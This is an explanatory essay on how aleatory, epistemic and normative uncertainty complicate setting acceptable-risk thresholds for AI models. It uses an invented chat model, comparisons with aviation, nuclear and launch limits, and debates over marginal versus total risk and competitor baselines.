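# Epistemic, aleatory and normative uncertainty in AI risk, and how each complicates setting an acceptable safety level

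## The three kinds of uncertainty and what an acceptable risk is

A safety standard for an artificial intelligence (AI) system sets how much risk of harm its developers and users may impose on people. Regulators have long set such standards for dams, aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Governments and AI companies now write them for AI models too, including large language models. They face three kinds of uncertainty when they do. Aleatory uncertainty concerns outcomes that people treat as chance, such as the number of failures in a year at a known failure rate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more evidence could in principle reduce. Normative uncertainty is doubt, or disagreement between people, about which values or principles should determine how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who mistakes one kind for another is likely to choose the wrong remedy,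 for instance by ordering more tests when the people affected agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk they are willing to bear.

### Risk, safety and thresholds

In technical usage, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words. Analysts often multiply the two, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills one. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of a volcano, where an enormous eruption may carry less risk than a moderate one if the moderate one is far more likely. The paper also breaks risk down into the hazard (the source of the harm), the exposure (who or what could be harmed) and the vulnerability of those exposed. It points out that even a minimal hazard can produce a high risk when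 exposure is high, which makes the breakdown useful for consumer AI.

No working technology is without risk, so safety engineers long ago stopped using "safe" to mean "without risk". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and places the definition in a tradition that includes William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). Calling a system safe in this sense combines an estimate of how large the risk is with a judgment that people may take a risk of that size, which no measurement of the system can supply. A risk is acceptable if a decision-maker judges that it may be taken, given the benefits and the alternatives. The same level of risk can be acceptable for a drug that treats a fatal disease and unacceptable for one that treats hay fever, and it can become unacceptable when a safer drug comes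 onto the market.

Habli adds that anyone who judges a risk acceptable has to say to whom it is acceptable and given what else. He also says that freedom from unacceptable risk is almost never certain, so an honest claim of safety comes with a degree of confidence. He uses "safety" more narrowly than many people who write AI standards, keeping it for unintended harm and classing malicious harm as a security event. A standard for a general-purpose AI model has to cover both, since the same model can mislead a well-meaning user and help a malicious one.

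To turn a judgment about acceptable risk into a rule, someone has to set a limit. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and an activity that exceeds it may not go ahead unchanged. For a dam, the limit might be a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a failure that kills more than 100 people. A capability threshold is a limit based on what an AI model can do, and reaching it triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might decide not to release a model without extra protections once tests show that the model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent.

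Capabilities are easier to test than risks, which partly explains their appeal. But a capability leads to harm only if somebody wants to do the damage, obtains the materials and gets past the safeguards. A company that sets a capability threshold makes assumptions about each of these steps, and so takes a view on acceptable risk, even if it never states it.

### Where the three concepts come from

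The word "aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and a roll of dice is still the standard example. Knowing that the dice are fair does not help anyone predict the next roll. More data can improve the estimate of a probability distribution, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes, but it does not remove the variability itself.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle the question. The paper also borrows an example from the machine-learning researchers Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with so little data that she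 hardly trusts the figure. The first forecast involves aleatory uncertainty but almost no epistemic uncertainty, while the second involves plenty of both.

A town council faces normative uncertainty if it knows that a new road will save every commuter ten minutes a day and kill one person a year, but does not know whether it should build the road.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern idea of probability has had two meanings since it emerged around 1660. It meant both the stable frequency with which dice and similar devices produce their results and the degree of belief that evidence warrants. In statistics, frequentists still treat probability as long-run frequency, while Bayesians treat it as degree of belief. *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* (2017) traces the dispute over aleatory and epistemic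 uncertainty to the habit of pairing each with one of these schools.

Economists drew a different line. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), kept the word "risk" for cases where one can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where one cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937: a game of roulette was not uncertain in his sense, but the prospect of a European war was, because nobody had any scientific basis for calculating its probability. Knight's pair does not match the aleatory and epistemic pair, although writers often run them together. It separates milder ignorance from worse. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, treat this as a matter of severity and illustrate it with two people about to toss a coin. One has tossed it 1,000 times and satisfied herself that it is fair. The other has never seen it before and does not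 know its bias. The first can confidently put the chance of heads at one half, and the second may reasonably decline to name a number at all. (How to express such ignorance in figures is a subject of its own.)

In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a definition of risk that engineers could use in calculations. They defined a risk as the set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They also separated the frequency of an event from the analyst's confidence in that frequency, so that a single calculation could include both chance and ignorance without merging them. The vocabulary never settled. In a later paper, under the heading "Linguistic Chaos", Kaplan tabulated the competing senses of "probability", including the statistician's frequency, the Bayesian's degree of belief and several newer theories of vagueness.

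Risk researchers took up normative uncertainty later than the other two kinds. Bradley and Drechsler think decision theorists mostly ignored it because they assumed that a person's preferences fix her values and that she could hardly doubt her own preferences. They classify uncertainty by its nature as empirical (about what is the case), normative (about what is desirable or should be the case) or modal (about what is possible). In a 2020 book quoted by Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord define moral uncertainty as uncertainty about what we morally ought to do, all things considered. They define normative uncertainty more broadly, to include doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct. The broader sense matters for AI because two regulators may care equally about every human life and still disagree about whether to assess a tiny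 chance of an enormous disaster by multiplying its probability by its harm, as they would for any other risk. Also in 2020, Behnam Taebi and co-authors applied the concept to risk governance, where institutions and the public can be normatively uncertain as well as individuals.

### Is the line between chance and ignorance real?

A bettor treats a coin toss as chance. A physicist who had measured the coin's position, speed and spin as it left the thumb could predict the result with better than even odds, so she would attribute the bettor's uncertainty to ignorance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she does not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues,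 2025) discusses the coin in these terms and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of the situation, and that where the line falls depends on which experiments one can run.

Uncertainty about AI failures regularly moves between the aleatory and epistemic categories. Suppose that a medical chat assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug about once in a million answers. Engineers find no pattern in the failures, so they treat them as chance and estimate a rate. Weeks later, one of them notices that in every failed conversation the user had given a child's weight first in pounds and then in kilograms. The team can now predict which conversations will fail, and can fix the fault. The discovery changed the engineers' description of the inputs, not the assistant itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the general form of this with two groups of data points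 that overlap when plotted by a single feature. Where they overlap, nobody can tell which group a new point belongs to, however many points are collected. Adding a second feature separates the groups.

Even then, a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it draws its words from a probability distribution. The computer makes the draw with a number generator that follows a fixed procedure, so someone who knew the generator's starting value and the state of the machine could in principle repeat it. A company that serves millions of users has no practical use for this, so it treats the draw as chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) contains the same reasoning about dice: the uncertainty is wholly aleatory if nobody gathers further variables, and disappears if somebody measures every relevant physical quantity.

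Some statisticians conclude that aleatory uncertainty does not exist. On the strict Bayesian view in *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy*, all uncertainty is epistemic and randomness is only a way to express a lack of knowledge. Others doubt that the distinction is useful. Reviewing a committee's guidance on estimating earthquake hazard, reviewers for the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, found that the amount of uncertainty an analyst calls epistemic depends on the models she selects. They asked whether decision-makers need the separation at all. According to a report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, risk analysts sometimes say that ambiguity between the two kinds is unimportant if it does not affect the conclusions a decision-maker gets from a study.

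That last test is a fair one, but the labels often pass it. They bear first of all on what to do next. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a warning detector with a known rate of false alarms. If the difficulty is that nobody knows the rate well, research before the decision may pay for itself. If the rate is well known and simply too high, the main remedy is a more reliable detector. (Research is no guaranteed cure either, since it can uncover sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised.)

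Whether uncertainty is treated as epistemic or aleatory also affects the calculated risk. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence. Suppose an AI product has two filters, each with a 10% probability of letting a dangerous request through. If the filters fail independently, the probability that both fail together is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But suppose the 10% instead reflects the engineers' uncertainty about whether the filters share a design flaw that lets all dangerous requests through, and without the flaw neither filter ever fails. The probability of a joint failure is then 10%, ten times as high, and if the flaw exists, both filters will fail on every dangerous request.

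It seems best to treat the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty as a modelling choice with consequences, and to ask whoever draws it to justify it. A developer who calls a failure "random" is claiming that nobody could find its cause with reasonable effort. This factual claim may be false, and it is convenient for the developer.

### Doubt and disagreement about values

Normative uncertainty covers two situations. In the first, a single regulator is torn between the view that a risk is justified when the total benefits outweigh the total harms and the view that nobody should have to bear a serious risk for other people's convenience. In the second, two regulators each hold one of these views with complete conviction, so neither is in doubt, but their agency still has no answer. In both situations, the limit on acceptable risk would remain unsettled even if all the facts about the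 AI system were known. They call for different treatment because a person in doubt can weigh her own moral views against each other, while a divided agency needs a procedure that its members can accept.

One way to handle doubt about values is to treat it as doubt about facts and give each moral view a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1). Whether this is legitimate depends on what value judgements are, which philosophers disagree about. Bradley and Drechsler set out the main positions. Ethical subjectivists hold that an outcome is valuable to a person just because she wants it. On that view, she cannot be wrong about its value, and her apparent moral doubt is doubt about what the outcome would be like. Ethical cognitivists hold that there are facts about what is good, so moral doubt is doubt about those facts. On a further view, values are separate from facts, so someone could know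 every fact about an outcome and still be unsure how good it would be.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 against a simple version of cognitivism that equates an act's desirability with the probability that the act is good. Bradley and Drechsler restate his argument in Leonard Savage's decision theory, the one economists use most often. In this theory, coming to believe that you will perform an act does not change the probability that it is good. But suppose you learn that either the act is not good or you will not perform it. The probability that it is good then drops to zero if you are certain that you will perform it, but stays above zero if you are not. These two probabilities were supposed to be equal, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Philosophers dispute which, and Bradley and Drechsler think the argument favours neither subjectivists nor cognitivists.

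They do not take a side, but they argue that converting moral uncertainty into factual uncertainty makes it more severe, because it requires assigning probabilities to moral claims, which are much harder to settle than claims about cars or weather. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another. A regulator may assign 60% to both "this filter will block the next attack" and "benefits to some can justify risks to others". A run of attacks can show that she was badly wrong about the filter, but no comparable test exists for the principle. A survey can reduce her uncertainty about which risks people would accept, which is a factual matter, without helping her decide whether the people with most to lose should count for more.

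### An invented model and two harms

A hypothetical AI model has 100 million users, who hold 10 billion conversations with it each year, an average of 100 per user. All figures for this model are illustrative. The model could contribute to two harms. Harm A is serious injury to someone who relies on wrong medical advice from the model. Harm B is an attack that the model makes possible and that kills at least 1,000 people.

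Nobody can reasonably demand zero risk. If one conversation in 100 million led to Harm A, a typical user would have about a one-in-a-million chance of experiencing it each year, but about 100 serious injuries would still occur annually. Making the model 100 times safer would leave an average of one a year.

| | Harm A: injury from wrong medical advice | Harm B: attack that kills at least 1,000 people |
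|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | How many injuries occur this year at a known rate; which users suffer them | Whether an attack happens this year at a known yearly chance; how wind, place and timing affect the death toll |
| Epistemic | How often the advice is wrong; how often users follow it; what they would have done without the model | Whether the model can supply what an attacker lacks; how many people would try; whether the safeguards hold |
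| Normative | Whether injuries the model prevents can offset injuries it causes; whether a child whose parent asked the question deserves more protection than an adult who asked for himself | Whether 1,000 deaths in one event are worse than 1,000 separate deaths; what the developer owes to people who never used the model |

The two harms differ most in the middle row. For Harm A, the developer is like the person who has tossed the coin many times. With 10 billion conversations a year, a serious effort to trace injuries would yield a usable estimate of the rate, though never a perfect one. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses wind loads on buildings to show that engineers model random quantities from limited data, so their models of chance always contain some ignorance. For Harm B, the developer is like the person with the unfamiliar coin. There may be no past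 attack to count, and a year without one is weak evidence that the yearly chance is low.

Some entries could belong in another row. An attacker's decision to strike looks like chance to a company that knows nothing about the attacker. In the context of nuclear terrorism, the National Academies class the goals, motivations and capabilities of potential attackers as epistemic, because intelligence services can learn about them. An AI developer without an intelligence service may have no practical way to reduce the same uncertainty. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, two organisations can label the same unknown differently and both be right.

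The table also omits whatever nobody has thought of. Bradley and Drechsler would call this modal uncertainty. In a scheme with only three kinds, it has to count as epistemic, and it is the hardest kind of epistemic uncertainty to reduce. A developer can add a column for "any other harm", but she cannot assign it a probability or describe what would happen in that case.

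## Deciding what the safety level counts

A limit of "one in a million" is meaningless until someone specifies what is being counted and what the million refers to. A regulator setting such a limit for an AI model has to decide which harms to include and over what amount of use, period and territory to count them. She also has to decide how directly the model must contribute to a harm for it to count, and what situation to compare the result with. She cannot make these decisions by testing the model, because each one determines whose injuries the figure includes.

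She makes value judgements as soon as she lists the harms. Safety engineers normally start from a product's intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer who considered only intended use would leave out Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Harm A, serious injury from wrong medical advice, does not cover the user who spends a week in fear of a cancer he does not have. There may be good reasons to leave him out, such as that his fear is hard to measure and passes, but leaving him out is still a judgement about what matters.

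### One injury rate in three units

The invented model has 100 million users and 10 billion conversations a year, so the illustrative rate of one Harm A injury per 100 million conversations is also one injury per million users a year, or 100 injured people a year. The rate per conversation sounds negligible because hardly anyone worries about a single conversation. The rate per user sounds like a personal risk, comparable to the risk of driving to work. The total sounds worst because it leaves out everyone who used the model without harm.

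Each unit suggests a different duty. An engineer responsible for the rate per conversation will try to improve the answers and test them before release. A developer who owes each user a low yearly risk also has to consider how much people use the model, and perhaps give the heaviest users extra protection. Someone responsible for the total has to find the injured and ask whether the developer may keep adding users. The units come apart as soon as use grows:

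| | Injuries per conversation | Injuries per user per year | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Twice as many users | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 200 |
| Same users, twice as many conversations each | 1 in 100 million | 2 in a million | 200 |

A regulator who caps the total harm from each model demands more safety per conversation from a popular model than from an unpopular one. She may think this is right because the popular model exposes more people to harm, or wrong because it also benefits more people.

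A rule that refers only to the "probability of harm" leaves all this unspecified. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains at some time on 40% of such days, or that the probability of rain at any given minute is 40%, in which case it is almost sure to rain at some point that day. The AI Act's definition of risk does not name the event whose probability matters. If the event is "this conversation causes an injury", the probability for the invented model is 1 in 100 million. If the event is "some conversation causes an injury this year", and failures are independent across the year's 10 billion conversations, the probability for the same model is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^10,000,000,000, which is almost exactly 1.

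Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading puts its system in a lower risk class, and they suggest requiring estimates under several readings. A limit on the expected number of injuries would remove this ambiguity, since the rate per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations gives 100 on either reading. Someone would still have to choose which people to count together, which statisticians call choosing a reference class. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users write to the model in languages it handles badly, and they suffer 55 of the 100 injuries. Their risk is 5.5 in a million a year. The other 90 million users run a risk of 0.5 in a million, and the average across all users is still one in a million.

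If the limit applied only to the average, the developer could cut the average by 45% without helping any of the 10 million. Estimates for narrower groups describe a person's situation better, but they are less reliable because those groups contain fewer injuries. Some regulators also single out groups for moral reasons. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where they endanger schools, hospitals and prisons.

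### Period, territory and cause

Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a period of 12 months, which would suit the yearly business cycle. But a group that starts work on a biological weapon with a model's help may need several years to finish it, in which case a 12-month period would not include the attack. A longer period would include it but make the risk harder to estimate. The regulator has to adjust the limit to the period chosen, because a shorter period contains a smaller share of the risk and so needs a lower limit.

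The territory a safety level covers is easier to define for a nuclear power station than for an AI model. The American nuclear regulator applies its limit for individuals to people within one mile of the plant and its limit for groups to the population within 50 miles. A chat assistant has no comparable surrounding area, and Koessler and colleagues think that the territory for AI may have to be the whole world. A national agency could still decide to count only injuries at home, but it would then be treating harm to foreigners from a model licensed in its own country as outside its responsibility.

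The next decision is which harms count as caused by the AI. Under the legal "but-for" test, a model caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test alone is too broad, because a widely used model contributes to a vast number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, counting only harms that stem directly from the development, deployment or use of the AI. This would include harm to injured users and to the victims of malicious users, but not to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They admit that the line is blurry. Where it falls also depends on what developers are thought to be responsible for, and a trade union might draw it elsewhere.

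The but-for test can also count too little harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions hold every company liable anyway. Similarly, if a terrorist has access to five AI models and any one of them is enough for an attack, each developer can say that the attack would have happened without its model.

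### Total risk and marginal risk

Suppose that 100 of the invented model's users suffer serious injuries of this kind in a year, but that 150 would have done so without the model because they would have relied on websites, relatives or guesswork. The total risk is 100 injuries a year. The marginal risk, which is the difference the model makes, is minus 50 injuries a year.

The marginal figure is a net one, so injuries the model prevents can mask injuries it causes. Perhaps, of the 150 people who would be injured without the model, 120 escape injury because of it and 30 are injured either way, while the model injures 70 others who would otherwise have been unharmed. Under the but-for test, the model causes 70 injuries, which is a third figure for the same year. If only total harm matters, the model is a clear improvement. But one of the 70 may object that nobody asked her whether she would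 accept being injured to make the 120 safer.

For harms that already exist, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk. Such a limit fits the decision because withdrawing the invented model would not eliminate injuries. Marginal risk can also be easier to estimate. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing an AI system with the process it replaces because nobody may know the correct answers needed to score either one. European transport regulators have long had a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Koessler and colleagues add that the limit should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

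Marginal risk, however, has to be measured against a baseline that nobody observes. The 150 injuries are an estimate of what would have happened without the model, and the estimate gets worse as people forget how they managed without it. Some harms have no earlier period to compare against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the world without language models as its baseline, except in scenarios where people lose control of an AI, for which marginal and total risk are the same.

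### Competitors in the baseline

The hardest dispute is whether the baseline should include other companies' AI models. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their safety frameworks, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

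This makes some sense. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second company does little to make the world safer by refusing to explain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

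But Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds only if the attacker knows about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. It fails for accidents for a simpler reason. Suppose a rival's model injures three in a million of its users each year, and the developer of the invented model relaxes its checks until its own rate is the same. The invented model adds no risk when measured against the rival, but its 100 million users now suffer 300 injuries a year, up from 100.

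The baseline also moves. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a Harm B attack by up to 10% over the level created by existing models. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the chance is 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). After 25 it is more than ten times the original, even though every developer has followed the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth, especially for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw after release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, which includes no modern AI, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. Under a 10% rule with a pre-AI baseline, the second release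 in the example would already fail, at 21% above the original level.

Even without any growth over time, several developers can each point to the others' risk to justify their own. *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, criticizes the concept of marginal risk for this reason. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without any one of them, it would still be 96%, so each can claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points.

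A company that faces reckless rivals may still have a case for relaxing a costly safeguard that no longer protects anyone. That is an argument about what the company should do, and the company can make it openly while reporting its risk against a fixed pre-AI baseline. If it instead includes the rivals' recklessness in the baseline, its report no longer shows the total risk the public faces.

### Why a narrower limit must be a stricter one

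The total risk allowed can also exceed any single limit when a regulator divides one danger into several and sets a limit for each. For commercial rockets, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to allow an average of up to 30 casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and the blast wave from a distant explosion. (These are expected numbers of casualties, not probabilities that a casualty will occur.) Together the three limits allowed 90 in a million. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million.

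The limit for each hazard had to be about a third of the limit for all three combined. If the agency had applied 1 in 10,000 to each hazard separately, it would have tripled the total permitted risk, even though the number stayed the same. Limits add up in the same way when an AI regulator sets separate ones for biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, or for each of ten companies.

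Combining the limits changed which launches could pass. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* covered a Falcon 9 rocket whose first stage was to fly back to land. The FAA estimated the casualty risk at 76 in a million for the ascent and fly-back, 7 for the flight over Europe, and less than 3 for disposing of the upper stage. Almost all of this risk came from debris, so the launch far exceeded the old debris limit, though it would have met the later combined limit. Separate limits prevent an operator from using the whole allowance on one hazard. The value of that restriction depends on whether a casualty from debris is worse than one from poison gas, and the FAA evidently thought it was not.

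The FAA also stated the new limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of up to 149 in a million rounds down and passes. ACTA, a firm that analyses launch risks, objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that its estimates were too uncertain for the difference between 100 and 149 to be meaningful. It kept a separate limit on the risk to any one person, because the total risk can be low even when someone who lives under the flight path faces a high risk. Since the collective limit applies to each launch, the yearly number of expected casualties can rise with the number of launches.

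### Harms that resist counting

Casualties are at least all the same kind of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies might begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination or disinformation just because they need new measures. Injuries to users who write in languages the model handles poorly are already counted among the 100. But if the model gives these users worse service because of who they are, they may also suffer a separate wrong, which would occur even in a year when nobody was hurt.

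Rights raise similar problems. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, and that its seriousness depends partly on how the affected person perceives it. Different kinds of harm are usually compared in money, and courts sometimes put a price on a right. One EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully sending his personal data abroad, but nobody has a comparable price for free expression or the rule of law.

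Yet adding harms together requires a common unit. The standard formula for expected risk multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds the results: R = Σ P(E) × s(E), where P(E) is the probability of harm E and s(E) is its severity. Suppose that the invented model would cause 20 fewer injuries a year if it stored its users' medical histories, but that 4,000 people a year would have their histories exposed. Under the formula, storage lowers the total risk if one injury is as bad as more than 200 exposures, and raises it if one injury is as bad as fewer. Better estimates of the number of injuries and exposures would not settle how many exposures are as bad as one injury.

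Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms by severity instead of assigning them numerical values. People can agree on a ranking more easily, but it doesn't show how many of one harm equal another. Almost everyone would rank a serious injury above an exposed medical history, yet they could still disagree about whether 20 injuries are worse than 4,000 exposed histories. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a long series of court decisions could reveal how heavily judges weigh one right against another. They also suggest assessing severity first and estimating probabilities only for systems whose possible harms are grave enough. Regulators would then have fewer probabilities to estimate, but they would overlook small harms that accumulate, such as the slight effect of each social media post on a user's mood. A regulator could also set a separate limit for each kind of harm instead of adding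 them together. She would not have to state an exchange rate, but if a developer could reduce injuries only by exposing more medical histories, her limits would still determine how much of one harm could be traded for the other.

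## Choosing how much risk to accept

A developer who estimates the risk first and picks a limit afterwards will tend to pick one that her product meets. By then the model is finished and customers are waiting. If the estimate for Harm B is 1 in 2,000 a year, someone in the meeting will think of an industry that runs a larger risk, and if it is 1 in 500, someone will think of another. Koessler and colleagues recommend fixing the limit in advance for this reason: companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. (A limit on marginal risk requires an estimate of the baseline first, but the regulator can still set it before anyone estimates what the model adds.)

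Setting the limit early stops a company from adjusting it later, but the company may still be tempted to bias its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors, so that one estimates how much the model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, another estimates how much it helps the attacker release it, and so on. An assessor who supplies only one part of the estimate will find it harder to aim for a convenient total.

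A government could set the limit instead of the company. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and found that governments in these sectors commonly define the acceptable risk, while companies have to prove that they stay within it. Governments have often acted late. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. Whoever sets the limit still needs a method for choosing a number.

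### What people put up with and what they ask for

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour, an approach now known as revealed preference. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with each activity's benefit in dollars, based on what people spent on it or what it added to their income. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose than from activities imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

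If drivers accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, Starr's ratio would set the limit for a comparable imposed risk at 1 in 10 million. The invented model would then need different limits for its two harms, because its users choose to ask it about their health, while the victims of a Harm B attack may never have heard of it.

Death rates reflect the risks people put up with, not necessarily the risks they find acceptable. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus may not think the roads are safe enough, and he may not know what his risk is. Starr's method also needs a long record of use, which a new technology lacks. Regulators deal with this by comparing the new technology with something similar. When the American nuclear regulator set its safety goals in 1983, it compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. It is hard to say what the equivalent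 comparison for AI would be.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that existing levels of risk show what people accept. They asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, food colouring and nuclear power, and to say how much safer each would have to become to be acceptable. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which counts against the assumption. They wanted stricter standards for imposed risks, as Starr had found, but also for risks that seemed unfamiliar or beyond their control. People might well see the risks of AI in all three ways.

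*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

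These answers show a strong preference for caution, but they are hard to turn into a limit. Noetel puts the risk of flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If a conversation with a chatbot counts as a flight, the invented model's rate of one Harm A injury per 100 million conversations is already lower than aviation's. The 4,000 in Noetel's title seems to be based on deaths per year instead, since 4,000 × 150 is 600,000, roughly the number of people who would die in a year if five Dreamliners crashed every day, as he imagines. A respondent who ticked "as safe as aviation" probably had neither unit in mind. The question about the 1% risk is clearer, but the public is evenly split on it, so a regulator who reports the average answer will satisfy neither half.

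### Borrowing a number

Most regulators appear to have reviewed existing limits and copied one. Koessler and colleagues think this may be why so many limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that limit than it would be if each regulator had arrived at it independently.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
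| US aircraft | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
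| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap may come from scope, since a limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for a whole country's lorries and trains, but the gap is large for scope alone to explain. An AI regulator who copied an existing limit for 1,000 deaths could therefore set very different limits depending on which one they chose.

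The aviation figure is even easier to misuse. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives 1 in 10 million. The rule-makers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided by 100, so one in a billion is the allowance for each type of failure. A regulator who applied it to an AI model as a whole would be setting a limit 100 times stricter than the one for all of an aircraft's systems together.

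She would also struggle to repeat the derivation for AI, because it starts from an accident record and ends with a count of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify and bound their failure modes, whereas nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings. A borrowed limit is of little use without a way to check compliance.

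### When one accident kills many

A limit on the risk to each person does not prevent disasters. If eight Harm B attacks a year each killed 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and everyone were equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in one would be one in a million a year. That exactly meets the usual individual limit, but few people would consider it acceptable. Regulators therefore often add a limit on societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people.

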